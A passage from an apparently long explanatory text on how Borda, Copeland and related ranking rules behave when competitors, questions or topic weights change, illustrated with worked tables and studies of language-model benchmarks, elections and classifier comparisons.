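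In the comparison by Hariri and colleagues, Nanson's method was among those that agreed least with the others, with an average τ of 0.79 on AIME'24, 0.84 on BrUMO'25 and 0.86 on the pooled problems. Most of the disagreement is probably due to ties. Each round can remove about half of the field, and everyone removed in the same round shares a place. If 20 models were eliminated in groups of 10, 5, 3 and 1, leaving one winner, the result would have a τ of only 0.83 with a ranking that had no ties and ordered every other pair the same way. Baldwin's method usually removes one competitor at a time, and it averaged 0.92 on AIME'24, about the same as Borda.

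When Hariri and colleagues used only one attempt at each of the pooled problems, Nanson's method came closer than any other method to reproducing its own ranking from 80 attempts, with a τ of 0.89. But its τ with the accuracy ranking was only 0.81. A coarse ranking like this one is easier to reproduce, so its stability is weak evidence in the method's favor.

### Choosing a rule and reporting the result

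Borda works better when each question is a weak, noisy measure of the same ability, because it uses the full size of every margin. It also suits someone who needs one tool for many kinds of work. It is usually safer with few questions, since one close matchup can't move a competitor far.

Copeland makes more sense when the decision will come down to two finalists, or when beating weak opponents heavily should not count for much. It needs enough questions to make the majorities reliable. If a competitor beats every other by a clear margin, that is a strong reason to rank it first, whatever the Borda scores.

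A report can publish both rankings, because both rules start from the same margins. If the rankings agree, the reader doesn't have to choose between Condorcet and Borda. If they disagree, the reader needs the margins to see why, because the scores alone don't show it. In the five-question example, the Borda scores would still be 6, 7 and 2 if B had beaten A 3–2 and both had beaten C 4–1, which would make B the Condorcet winner. The Copeland scores would still be +2, 0 and −2 if A had won all five questions.

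The 190 margins between 20 competitors fit in a single grid. A reader can use the grid to calculate the Borda, Copeland and Kemeny–Young rankings and all three hybrids that start from Borda scores, though Nanson's and Baldwin's methods require summing the margins again after each removal. The reader can also see which wins are narrow enough to be luck. For the five questions, the grid has three entries: A over B by 1, A over C by 1 and B over C by 5. An examiner who publishes these can say with some confidence that B is better than C and that five questions are too few to place A.

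## When a competitor joins or leaves

If C withdraws from the five-question example, the Borda winner changes from B to A. B leads A by 7 to 6 with C included, and A leads B by 3 to 2 without C, even though their results against each other stay the same.

C adds a point to a competitor's total for every question on which that competitor beats it. That changes the gap between A and B only on questions 4 and 5, where C ranks between them and only B gains. The same count works for any newcomer X:

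change in (score of A − score of B) = (questions ordered A, X, B) − (questions ordered B, X, A)

On questions where X finishes above both or below both, it has no effect on the gap between them.

A newcomer can do more than swap two neighbours. In this table of seven questions, X reverses the order of everyone else:

| Position | Three questions | Two questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
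| First | C | B | A |
| Second | B | A | X |
| Third | A | X | C |
| Fourth | X | C | B |

| Competitor | Score without X | Questions on which it beats X | Score with X |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| X | – | – | 6 |

X comes last, and A beats it on every question, yet adding X reverses the order of the other three from C, B, A to A, B, C.

In *Paradoxes of Voting*, Fishburn (1974) studied cases like this, in which the competitor with the most points drops in the ranking once some of the losers leave. He used randomly generated ballots to estimate how common they are and concluded that the extreme forms are very unlikely in practice. Milder ones, where two close competitors swap places, are much more common.

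### Changing the rankings and changing the field

Borda violates *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), which requires the final order of two competitors to depend only on how each question orders those two.

The economist Kenneth Arrow stated the independence of irrelevant alternatives for a fixed list of competitors. Suppose two tables have the same competitors and the same number of questions, and each question orders A and B the same way in both tables. The final order of A and B must then also be the same in both, however differently the tables place everyone else. People who run leaderboards usually worry instead about the list of competitors changing while the existing results stay the same.

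A rule can pass Arrow's test and still reorder two competitors when a third joins or leaves. Suppose an organiser ranks any three competitors by question 1 alone and any two by question 2 alone. While the number of competitors is fixed, the order of A and B depends only on how one question orders them, so the rule passes Arrow's test. But when the third competitor leaves, the organiser switches from question 1 to question 2, which may order A and B the other way.

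That organiser's rule is odd because it has no connection between one size of field and the next. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) applies IIA across fields of different sizes as well as within one size, which makes it equivalent to requiring that removing a competitor never changes the order of the rest. If IIA holds in this wider sense, removing C can't change the order of A and B, because every question still orders them as before. Conversely, suppose that removing a competitor never changes the order of the rest. If two tables agree about A and B, removing everyone else from both, one at a time, leaves identical tables, so the rule must have ordered A and B the same way in both original tables.

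Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, connects the two more simply by treating a candidate who doesn't run as one whom every voter ranks last. This is exact for Borda and Copeland, because a competitor who is last on every question gives each of the others one extra point per question under Borda, or one extra win under Copeland, so their order doesn't change. Taking C out of the five-question example therefore has the same effect on the order of A and B as moving C below A on questions 4 and 5. After that move, the scores are 8 for A, 7 for B and 0 for C, so A leads by one point, as it did when C was absent.

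### Arrow's theorem

Arrow proved in 1950 that, with at least three competitors and at least two questions, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a ranking, possibly with ties, for every possible table.
- If every question puts A above B, the final ranking does too.
- No single question decides the order of every pair regardless of the others.
- It satisfies IIA.

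Borda and Copeland meet the first three conditions, so both must violate IIA on some table. *Majority rule* puts A above B whenever A beats B. It meets IIA but fails to produce a ranking when there is a majority cycle.

A special case shows where the contradiction comes from. Suppose the rule treats all questions alike and all competitors alike, and we apply it to the three-question cycle from the first section, with the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If we rename A as B, B as C and C as A, we get the same three rankings in a different order. So whatever the rule decides about A against B, it must also decide about B against C and C against A. If it put A above B, it would also have to put B above C and C above A, which is impossible in a ranking. It can't put B above A for the same reason. So it must tie them, although A is ahead of B on two of the three questions. Maskin uses this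 step in his own proof.

By IIA, the rule must then tie any two competitors who split three questions 2–1, whatever else is in the table. Suppose the rankings on the three questions are C, A, B; A, C, B; and A, B, C. A is ahead of C on two questions, and C is ahead of B on two, so the rule must tie A with C and C with B. A and B must then tie as well, but A is above B on all three questions and has to rank higher.

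Arrow's full proof reaches the same result without assuming equal treatment. It needs only that no one question is a dictator.

In practice, ranked voting methods violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) notes that none now in use satisfies it. Arrow's theorem covers only rules that start from rankings, though. A student's average exam mark doesn't depend on who else sat the exam. Converting the marks to ranks loses that independence but removes the need for a common unit.

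The theorem also leaves open how often a rule fails, and by how much. On both counts, Borda and Copeland differ.

### What a newcomer can do to a Copeland ranking

In the cycle of three competitors and three questions, all three have a Copeland score of 0. Suppose D joins and finishes directly below C every time:

| Position | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
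| Second | B | C | D |
| Third | C | D | A |
| Fourth | D | A | B |

B beats C, so it also beats D. A loses to C, so it also loses to D. B and C now have a score of +1, and A and D have −1. A still beats B on two questions out of three, but it was tied with B before and now ranks below it.

A newcomer changes the Copeland gap between A and B only if A and B get different results against it, and then by at most two points. When no pairs are drawn, the gap is always even. One newcomer can therefore break a tie, as D does here, or reduce a two-point lead to a tie, but reversing a lead takes at least two newcomers. Under Borda, one newcomer can change the gap by up to one point per question.

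A Condorcet winner stays first under Copeland as long as it beats the newcomer, however the newcomer fares against the others. In the five-question example, A is first whether or not C takes part. The order of the lower places can still change.

Both rules also satisfy Rubinstein's weaker condition from the section on Copeland, which *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* calls independence of irrelevant defeats. A newcomer can therefore change the order of A and B only through its results against them.

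### Clones

In the last example, D is a *clone* of C, meaning that the two are adjacent in every question's ranking. Clones are common when some competitors are closely related, such as two versions of one AI model or one algorithm with two settings.

Adding a clone of competitor C makes every other competitor's result against C count twice. Under Copeland, a competitor that beats C gets a second win, and one that loses to C gets a second loss. Under Borda, every other competitor gets its points against C a second time.

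A competitor also gains from a weaker clone of itself, because it beats the clone on every question. Suppose A beats B on nine questions out of ten, and then slightly weaker versions of B join, finishing just behind B on every question. Each one adds 9 points to A's Borda score and 10 to B's.

| Weaker versions of B | A's Borda score | B's Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 18 | 11 |
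| 8 | 81 | 81 |
| 9 | 90 | 91 |

With nine such versions competing, B comes first. If B had lost all ten questions to A, no number of weaker versions would put B first, since each would add 10 points to both A and B.

Copeland keeps A first throughout, because A beats B and every version of it. Clones of a Condorcet winner's rivals can never displace it. Clones can change the Copeland ranking only where there is a cycle or a drawn pair, as in the example with D. Clones can affect a ranking without anyone intending it, although a developer who understands the arithmetic can enter extra versions on purpose.

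### How often it happens

Gordienko and colleagues tested whether adding a model can change the order of the others, using language model results from HELM, the Stanford test suite, on the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam. In each subject they ranked the 15 most accurate models on accuracy, answering time and length of output. They averaged the three ranks, which is a Borda count with three questions, then added one more model and repeated the ranking and averaging. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least two of the original 15 changed order.

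When Llama-2 joined the ranking for high-school world history, Claude-3-Opus fell from third to fifth, Qwen1.5 rose from fourth to third, and GPT-3.5 rose from fifth to fourth. Llama-2 was less accurate than all the others, but it answered faster than Claude-3-Opus and more slowly than GPT-3.5, so GPT-3.5 gained a point for speed that Claude-3-Opus didn't.

The figure of 44 includes every subject in which even one of the 105 pairs among the fifteen models changed. With three metrics, scores run only from 0 to 42, so many models must be tied or a point apart. Accuracy and speed also tend to conflict, as in the cycles in the first section, so a Borda count over many subjects, all scored on accuracy, would probably change less.

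Adding more questions would not by itself prevent these reversals. If we repeat the five-question example a thousand times, adding C still reverses the order of A and B, because C's effect grows as fast as the gap between them. Reversals depend on how much the questions disagree. If every question gave the same order, a newcomer could widen the existing gaps but not reverse them. Zhang and Hardt (2024), whom Gordienko and colleagues cite, used Arrow's theorem to describe a trade-off of this kind between diversity and stability in benchmarks made up of many tasks.

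Elections show smaller effects. In the American races that Fox and Bruyns recounted, removing some of the losers changed the winner of a tie-averaged Borda count 4.3% of the time. Sana and colleagues measured changes anywhere in the ranking in 1,070 Scottish local elections. They removed each candidate in turn, recomputed the order of the rest, and counted the pairs that had changed places. Their score is 1 if no removal changes the order of the remaining candidates and 0 if every removal reverses it.

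One ward in Renfrewshire had five candidates in 2022. Removing each candidate in turn left six pairs that could change places, for a total of 30 chances. Borda changed 2 of them, for a score of 0.93, while counting first places changed 6 and the single transferable vote, which Scotland uses, changed 8. Over all the elections, Borda had the best score more often than any of the four other rules, and it also did best on made-up ballots.

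The study did not test Copeland, but its figures show that Copeland would have changed nothing in that ward. The Borda order there agreed with every majority, so the majorities contained no cycle. The ballots also favour stability less than they might seem to, because Scottish voters often rank only as many candidates as there are seats, and the study's Borda count gave unlisted candidates no points.

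Borda's advantage over other ways of giving points for places has also been proved. A rule can rank a full field and every smaller field within it, and those rankings may be inconsistent with one another. According to *Voting paradoxes*, an article in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, any inconsistent set of rankings that Borda can produce is also possible under every other scale of points, while the others allow inconsistencies that Borda never does. With six competitors, counting first places allows more than 10⁵⁰ times as many different sets of rankings as Borda. The theorem only compares Borda with other scales of points, so it doesn't cover Copeland.

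### A skating result that changed afterwards

The best-known case in sport is from the 1995 World Figure Skating Championships. Before Michelle Kwan skated, two of her rivals stood second and third. She finished fourth, and the judges' rankings of her made those two swap places, though neither had skated again.

Figure skating later adopted the one-by-one system, which ranks skaters by their Copeland scores and breaks ties by Borda. This makes such swaps less likely but doesn't rule them out. Suppose the seven questions in the example with X are seven judges, and X skates last.

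| Skater | Copeland before X | Borda before X | Copeland after X | Borda after X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | +1 | 13 |
| B | 0 | 7 | +1 | 12 |
| C | 0 | 8 | −1 | 11 |
| X | – | – | −1 | 6 |

Before X skates, A, B and C are in a cycle, and the tie-break puts them in the order C, B, A. After X skates, the order is A, B, C, X. The one-by-one system reverses the order of the three leaders, just as the plain Borda count does.

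### When a significance test depends on the field

Researchers who compare machine-learning algorithms on many datasets often follow the average ranks with a test of which differences are larger than chance. The usual test declares A and B different if their average ranks are further apart than

z × √(L(L + 1) / (6M))

where L is the number of algorithms, M is the number of datasets, and z is a constant that depends on how strict the test is and how many pairs it compares. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, showed that the other algorithms can change the verdict on A and B in either direction.

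New competitors can create a difference between two existing ones. In one constructed example, A and B each beat the other on 10 of 20 datasets by the same amount, so a direct comparison shows no difference. Then C, D and E join. All three finish between B and A on the ten datasets that B wins, and none of them does on the other ten. B's average rank is now 1.5 places better than A's, which exceeds the test's threshold of 1.4, so the two algorithms count as different.

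Adding competitors can also hide a real difference. Suppose B is better than A, and C, D and E are far better than both. The gap in average rank between A and B stays the same, because none of the other three ranks between them, but going from two algorithms to five makes the threshold for significance √5 times as high, or about 2.2 times. In a simulation with 20 datasets, a direct comparison detected the difference 94% of the time and the average-rank test less than 5% of the time.

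The same thing happens with real results. Benavoli and colleagues ran seven standard classifiers on 54 datasets. They compared two of them, naive Bayes and a more elaborate version called hidden naive Bayes, alongside every set of two, three or four of the others.

| Others in the comparison | Choices tested | Choices in which the pair differs significantly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 |
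| 4 | 5 | 3 |

The most common example in practice is probably one they credit to a reviewer. A researcher compares a new algorithm and several weaker variants of it with an existing method. On questions where the existing method wins, it finishes one place ahead of the new algorithm. On questions where the new algorithm wins, all its variants finish between the two, so it is many places ahead. The variants are clones, and they inflate the new algorithm's lead even if the researcher included them only to show which parts of the design matter.

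Benavoli and colleagues recommend testing each pair using only that pair's results. The *sign test* checks whether the margin is larger than chance would produce. The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* also uses the sizes of the differences, so it detects more real differences, but it assumes they are spread symmetrically. For the two versions of naive Bayes, the Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of 0.0002 whoever else is in the comparison.

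The other competitors still matter a little, because a researcher who tests more pairs has to set a stricter significance threshold for each. Benavoli and colleagues set it at 0.0042 for four classifiers, and the same formula gives about 0.0012 for all seven. This pair passes both thresholds, but a closer pair might fail the stricter one.

### Freezing the field

An organiser can keep newcomers from changing the order of existing competitors by scoring everyone against a fixed list of reference competitors. A competitor's score is the number of reference competitors it beats, added up over the questions, so a newcomer changes no score except its own.

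The drawback is that the choice of references permanently decides close comparisons. In the five-question example, with C as the only reference, B scores 5 and A scores 3, and B stays ahead even if C hasn't competed for years. With A and B as the references, and half a point for a competitor's comparison with itself, A leads by 5.5 to 4.5. Neither list is obviously the right one. The order of A and B stays the same when other competitors join or leave, but the method still breaks Arrow's version of the condition, because that order depends on how A and B did against the references.

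References also go out of date. Once several newcomers beat every reference on every question, they all tie at the maximum score. To separate them, the organiser has to choose new references, which may change the order of the old competitors.

### Tables in which majorities agree

Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule must work on every possible table, but real tables are often more orderly. If the majorities contain no cycle, Copeland's ranking agrees with them, and whether A ranks above B depends only on the margin between the two. So Copeland satisfies IIA as long as none of the tables being compared contains a cycle.

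The oldest guarantee of this is *single-peakedness*, which Duncan Black studied in 1948. It requires that the competitors can be ordered along a line, such as from small to large models, so that on each question they rank lower the further they are from the best spot in either direction. The best spot can differ between questions.

Of any three competitors in such a table, the one in the middle is never last among the three. Call it B, with A on one side and C on the other. If A beats B, then A is above B on more than half of the questions. B isn't last on any of those, so C is, and A also beats C. This rules out a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The same argument with A and C swapped rules out the reverse cycle.

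The five-question example is single-peaked, with the competitors on the line in the order A, B, C. Either A or B is first on every question, and B is never last. Adding C still reverses the Borda order of A and B, so single-peakedness does not make Borda stable, although it does make Copeland stable.

Gordienko and colleagues checked how often language-model results have this structure. They used 83 sets of three to nine models, the 57 MMLU subjects and various sets of metrics, four of which measure accuracy and two efficiency (answering time and output length). They also tested for *group separability*, in which any set of models splits into two groups such that each metric puts one of the groups entirely above the other. With an odd number of metrics, this also rules out cycles. For every choice of three metrics, they found:

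| Metrics used | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Majorities give a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.4% | 88.3% | 99.9% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.8% | 53.6% | 80.8% |

The first row is less impressive than it looks because the four accuracy metrics differ only in how much extra text or odd formatting they allow in an answer, so they are close to being four copies of one question. The last row is a better test, and about one table in five there still contains a cycle. The first section's figure of 51 subjects out of 57 is higher because it counted any subject with at least one cycle anywhere among the models and metrics.

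With three metrics, the share of tables that were single-peaked fell from 93% with three models to 23% with nine. But the majorities still gave a ranking in 80% of the tables with nine models, compared with 14% when each metric ranks the models at random.

Results on other data were weaker. Gordienko and colleagues ranked seven classifiers by accuracy, training time and prediction time on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public machine learning collection. None of the tables was single-peaked and four were group-separable, although the majorities gave a ranking in 40 of them.

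Anyone relying on this structure has to check it again whenever someone joins, because a newcomer can create the first cycle. Tests marked only right or wrong don't need this check. Both rules order competitors by accuracy on such tests, as shown earlier, so a newcomer can't change the order of the others. An examiner could make the order stable on any test by marking it pass or fail, but would lose all the finer distinctions.

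### Reporting pairs

The grid of margins recommended in the last section is also stable, because a newcomer adds a row and a column without changing any existing entries. However, the grid may contain cycles, so it doesn't guarantee the organiser a single ranked list, and readers of a leaderboard usually want to know who is first.

Gordienko and colleagues suggest publishing as much of a ranking as the margins support. They would publish the full ranking if the majorities form one. If not, they would name the Condorcet winner or, if there isn't one, publish the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it. They would then choose within that group by whichever measure matters most to the user.

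Of the 80 OpenML datasets, 40 had a full ranking and another 21 had a Condorcet winner. Of the remaining 19, 18 had a group smaller than the whole field. But with seven classifiers, a group of six would also count as smaller, and it wouldn't help anyone choose.

### Maskin's weaker condition

Maskin argues that IIA is too strict. His weaker condition, described in the last section, also lets the order of A and B depend on how many competitors rank between them on each question. Borda meets this condition because the gap between A's and B's points on a question is one more than the number of competitors between them. Copeland doesn't meet it. In the cycle of three, A and B tie under both rules. If C moves from first to last on question 3, the order of A and B and the number of competitors between them stay the same on every question. But under Copeland, A now beats both of the others and comes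 first, while under Borda, A and B still tie.

His reason is that the competitors in between carry information. Suppose 45% of voters rank x, z, y and the other 55% rank y, x, z. With 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place, x beats y by 245 to 210 for every hundred voters. If the first group changes its ranking to x, y, z, then y beats x by 255 to 245, although no voter has changed the order of x and y. Maskin thinks this is reasonable, because a voter who puts z between x and y probably sees a bigger difference between them than one who puts them side by side. He proves that this is true on average if, before the vote, there is no reason to expect any competitor to be rated differently from the others.

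The weaker condition still prevents the kind of spoiler that worries people about elections, in which a newcomer takes first places from a similar candidate and lets a third one win. Maskin gives an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries:

| Share of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump | Kasich | Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio | Kasich | Trump |
| 35% | Kasich | Trump | Rubio |

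Trump has the most first places, although 60% of the voters prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters had ranked Rubio last, Kasich would have had 60% of the first places. No voter ranks Rubio between Kasich and Trump, so under Maskin's condition Rubio can't affect their order, and Kasich wins the Borda count whether or not Rubio runs.

Maskin proved that Borda is the only rule that meets this weaker condition together with several modest ones, such as treating all voters alike, treating all candidates alike and never penalising a candidate for moving up. With three candidates, the result requires one of these other conditions, a mild form of population consistency. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs rules for three candidates that are far from Borda but still satisfy the weaker condition and other sensible requirements. *Good election rules with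 more than three candidates are Borda* shows that the consistency condition is unnecessary when there are more than three candidates and a finite number of voters.

Accepting Maskin's condition means accepting that C's placement determines whether A or B ranks higher in the five-question example, because C ranks between them on questions 4 and 5. How reasonable that is depends on how C entered the field. His argument about averages assumes that nobody can tell the candidates apart in advance, and clones break that assumption. If four copies of C join the table, five competitors rank between B and A on each of questions 4 and 5 instead of one, and B's lead over A grows from 1 point to 9, even though the copies provide no new evidence about how far apart A and B are.

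## When questions are added, dropped or pooled

An examiner can also change the questions while keeping the same competitors, by adding a second paper to an exam, dropping a faulty item or merging two benchmarks. These changes affect Borda and Copeland rankings very differently.

### Pooling two sets of questions

If B comes first on two separate exams, it would be odd for B to lose first place when the examiner merges them. The *reinforcement* condition, which Lanctot and colleagues call population consistency, forbids this. The version in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) requires that, if any competitors win on both sets of questions, exactly those competitors win on the pooled set.

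Borda satisfies reinforcement because its scores add up. If W scores at least as high as X on each set of questions, W's total is at least as high as X's, and it is higher if W was ahead on either set.

Reinforcement is also most of what defines Borda. Young's 1974 theorem, as Suzuki and colleagues summarise it, singles out the rule by four conditions:

- The names of the competitors don't matter.
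- With only one question, its top competitor wins.
- If every pair is drawn, everyone ties.
- The rule satisfies reinforcement.

Copeland meets the first three conditions. On a single question the top competitor beats everyone, and if every margin is zero, every score is zero. Reinforcement is therefore the only one of the four that distinguishes Copeland from Borda.

In 1975 Young proved a broader theorem about rules that treat all questions alike and all competitors alike. If enough copies of one set of questions can outweigh any other fixed set under such a rule, the rule satisfies reinforcement exactly when it gives points for places and adds them up. Any scale of points satisfies reinforcement, including one point for first place and none for the rest.

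Condorcet's election of Peter, Paul and Jack has already shown points missing the Condorcet winner. A smaller example needs only five questions:

| Position | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | B | B | C |
| Second | B | B | A | C | A |
| Third | C | C | C | A | B |

A beats both B and C by 3–2. But A and B each have two first places, two second places and one last place, so they tie under any scale that gives points by place.

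### How Copeland fails

The nine rankings from Saari's cancellation argument have already shown Copeland breaking reinforcement. These are the scores behind that failure:

| Questions | Borda scores of A, B, C | Copeland scores of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Six in the doubled cycle | 6, 6, 6 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Three others | 4, 5, 0 | 0, +2, −2 |
| All nine | 10, 11, 6 | +2, 0, −2 |

Pooling costs B first place under Copeland but not under Borda.

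A defender of Copeland could answer that B only tied on the six questions, along with everyone else. The next example removes that excuse. Five competitors sit two exam papers. Paper 1 has 14 questions:

| Position | Three questions | Two questions | Three questions | Three questions | Three questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | B | C | E |
| Second | D | D | A | D | C |
| Third | B | E | C | B | B |
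| Fourth | E | C | D | E | A |
| Fifth | C | B | E | A | D |

Paper 2 has 13:

| Position | Three questions | One question | Three questions | Three questions | Three questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | B | C | E |
| Second | D | D | D | A | B |
| Third | C | E | C | B | C |
| Fourth | E | B | E | D | A |
| Fifth | B | C | A | E | D |

On each paper, A beats three opponents, B, C and D beat two each, and E beats one. The two Copeland rankings are identical, with A alone in first place. On the 27 pooled questions the Copeland order is C, B, A, D, E, and C beats everybody. C's margins show how this happens:

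| C against | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | +5 | +3 |
| B | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| D | +4 | −1 | +3 |
| E | −2 | +5 | +3 |

On each paper, C narrowly loses two pairs that it wins by more on the other paper, so it wins all four when the papers are pooled. A pair's pooled margin is the sum of its margins on each paper, and can't be worked out from who won the pair on each one. An organiser who publishes only the Copeland ranking of each paper therefore leaves out the margins a reader would need to work out the pooled ranking.

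Copeland thus fails even the weaker condition that if two sets of questions give the same full ranking, pooling them should give that ranking too. *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* (2016) notes that Kemeny–Young, which picks the order that agrees with the most pairwise votes, satisfies this condition. However, Kemeny–Young can still give a different winner when two sets with the same winner are pooled.

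Other rules that elect Condorcet winners also break reinforcement, but only when there are enough questions. Brandt, Dong and Peters show that with three competitors, every such rule breaks it on some set of eight questions or fewer. They found a rule that never breaks it with up to seven questions, but that rule uses complicated scoring that favours some competitors by name. If such a rule must also treat all questions and all competitors alike, it fails on some set of five questions or fewer.

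### An extra question that hurts its winner

If A is first and an examiner adds a single question on which A is ahead of B, B should not take over first place. Voting theorists call this condition *participation*, because a voter who ranked A above B and whose ballot made B win would have got a better result by not voting.

Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more candidates, every rule that names one winner and always elects the Condorcet winner sometimes violates participation. His proof used 25 voters. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, reduced this to 12 using a computer search. The search also produced such a rule for four candidates that satisfies participation with up to 11 voters, so 12 is the smallest possible number.

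Moulin's theorem only requires that the new ballot put the old winner above the new one. Under Copeland, something worse can happen: a competitor can lose first place because of a question on which it came first. In this example, five competitors have faced four questions:

| Position | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | New question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | B | B | C | A | A |
| Second | A | A | D | C | B |
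| Third | C | C | E | D | C |
| Fourth | D | D | B | E | D |
| Fifth | E | E | A | B | E |

On the first four questions, A beats C, D and E by 3–1 and loses to B by 3–1. B draws 2–2 with C, D and E. The new question turns B's three draws into wins and narrows B's win over A to 3–2.

| Competitor | Copeland before | Copeland after | Borda before | Borda after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +2 | 10 | 14 |
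| B | +1 | +4 | 9 | 12 |
| C | +1 | 0 | 11 | 13 |
| D | −1 | −2 | 7 | 8 |
| E | −3 | −4 | 3 | 3 |

Coming first on the new question moves A from first to second under Copeland and from second to first under Borda. Under Borda, a competitor in first place overall can never lose that place by coming first on a new question, because it gains more points from that question than anyone else.

B is the Condorcet winner on the five questions, so any rule that elects Condorcet winners and puts A first on the four questions must then move A out of first place. Some rules that elect Condorcet winners avoid this because they don't put A first on the four. *Minimax*, for example, picks the competitor whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad. On the four questions that is B, whose worst result is a draw.

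Minimax has a different flaw, since it can elect a competitor that loses to every other. Holliday (2026), in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement*, proved that this is part of a general trade-off. No rule can do all four of these things:

- elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one;
- never elect a competitor that loses to every other;
- never drop a winner because of an added ballot that ranks it first;
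- keep ties rare, so that one suitable extra ballot can always make any of the tied winners the sole winner.

Borda gives up only the first and minimax only the second. Copeland keeps the first two and fails the third.

Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting*, used simulations to estimate how often a winner loses after gaining another first place, and found that this happens more often as the number of candidates grows. They cite an earlier study in which the probability of Moulin's broader paradox with four candidates stayed below 4% for every rule tested except Copeland. They also argue that overall rates understate the problem for anyone choosing between two rules. Most elections have the same winner under both, so the relevant figure is the failure rate among elections where the winners differ.

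### Near-duplicates and topics

A question that closely repeats another counts whatever the original measures twice. In the running five-question example, three questions rank the competitors A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, so Copeland puts A first. If the examiner adds a paraphrase of question 5, which ranks B first, A draws 3–3 with both B and C, and B is first alone. A second paraphrase puts A last. Paraphrases can also change the Borda winner. Borda puts B ahead of A by 7 to 6 on the original questions, but adding two paraphrases of question 1, which ranks A first, would put A ahead by 10 to 9.

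Few tests contain duplicate questions, but many have an uneven mix of topics, which has the same effect. If three of the five questions are on algebra, algebra gets 60% of the weight, perhaps only because algebra questions are easy to write. An examiner can correct for this by giving every topic the same total weight and dividing it equally among the topic's questions. Points and margins are then weighted sums, and the rest of each rule is unchanged.

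The result depends on how the examiner draws the topics:

| How the questions count | Borda scores of A, B, C | Copeland order |
|---|---|---|
| Every question equally | 6, 7, 2 | A, B, C |
| Q1–Q3 are one topic, Q4 and Q5 are two more | 2, 5, 2 | B, C, A |
| Q1–Q3 are one topic, Q4 and Q5 are another | 2, 3, 1 | B, A, C |
| Q1, Q2 and Q3 are three topics, Q4 and Q5 are a fourth | 6, 5, 1 | A, B, C |

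No competitor's result on any question changes between these rows, yet A's place under Copeland ranges from first to last, and the Borda winner changes too. An organiser could choose the questions or the grouping to make a particular competitor win, but honest examiners also have to choose the questions and how to group them.

Weighting by question suits a test whose mix of questions matches the work the competitors will do. Weighting by topic makes more sense when the mix only reflects how the questions happened to be collected. But it gives small topics a large influence, and their results are the noisiest. In the table's second row, two questions carry two thirds of the weight. When neither weighting is clearly right, an organiser can publish both, as MTEB does with its averages over tasks and over task types.

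Weights cannot create a majority cycle in a single-peaked table if their total is odd. Gordienko and colleagues point out that giving a ranking an integer weight is the same as repeating it that many times, and a repeated ranking has the same peak as the original.

Another method is to find the winner of each topic and then count the topics each competitor wins. This can change the result even when the topics are the same size. Suppose A beats B by 2–1 on algebra and by 2–1 on geometry, and B beats A by 3–0 on statistics. B leads by 5–4 on questions, but A leads by 2–1 on topics. With only two competitors, Borda and Copeland agree at every step, so the difference comes entirely from counting in two stages. Weighting the three topics equally would still put B ahead.

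### Resampling the questions

Even a well-balanced test contains only some of the questions it might have contained. To estimate how much a ranking owes to that selection, an examiner can use a method that statisticians call the *bootstrap*:

1. Draw as many questions as the test has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Recompute the ranking.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and report how often each order appears.

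In the five-question example, the frequencies can be calculated exactly because they depend only on how many draws rank the competitors A, B, C, and each draw has a 60% chance of doing so.

| Draws ranking A, B, C | Chance | Borda lead of A over B | Copeland score of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | +5 | +2 |
| 4 | 25.9% | +2 | +2 |
| 3 | 34.6% | −1 | +2 |
| 2 | 23.0% | −4 | −2 |
| 1 | 7.7% | −7 | −2 |
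| 0 | 1.0% | −10 | −2 |

Every change of one question moves the Borda gap by 3 points. The Copeland score stays put until the margin crosses zero, and then A drops from first to last in a single step. The orders recur as follows:

| Order | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 33.7% | 68.3% |
| B, A, C | 57.6% | 0% |
| B, C, A | 8.7% | 31.7% |

Borda's winner, B, stays first in 66% of the resamples, and Copeland's winner, A, in 68%. So Borda's winner is no more secure here, even though Borda's scores change gradually. Readers can see from Borda's narrow 7 to 6 lead that the result may be fragile, but Copeland scores don't show how close the pairs were.

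These percentages show how often a result holds up when the questions are resampled, not the probability that a competitor is really better. Suppose A beats B on 55 of 100 questions. A keeps its lead in about 82% of resamples, but if the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 55 to 45 about 37% of the time.

The bootstrap can also be overconfident, since it can only reuse the questions it has. No question in the example has C ahead of B, so B ranks above C in every resample, even though a 5–0 sweep can happen by luck. Near-duplicate questions also make the bootstrap overconfident, because it treats them as independent evidence. If the questions come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, it is better to resample whole groups.

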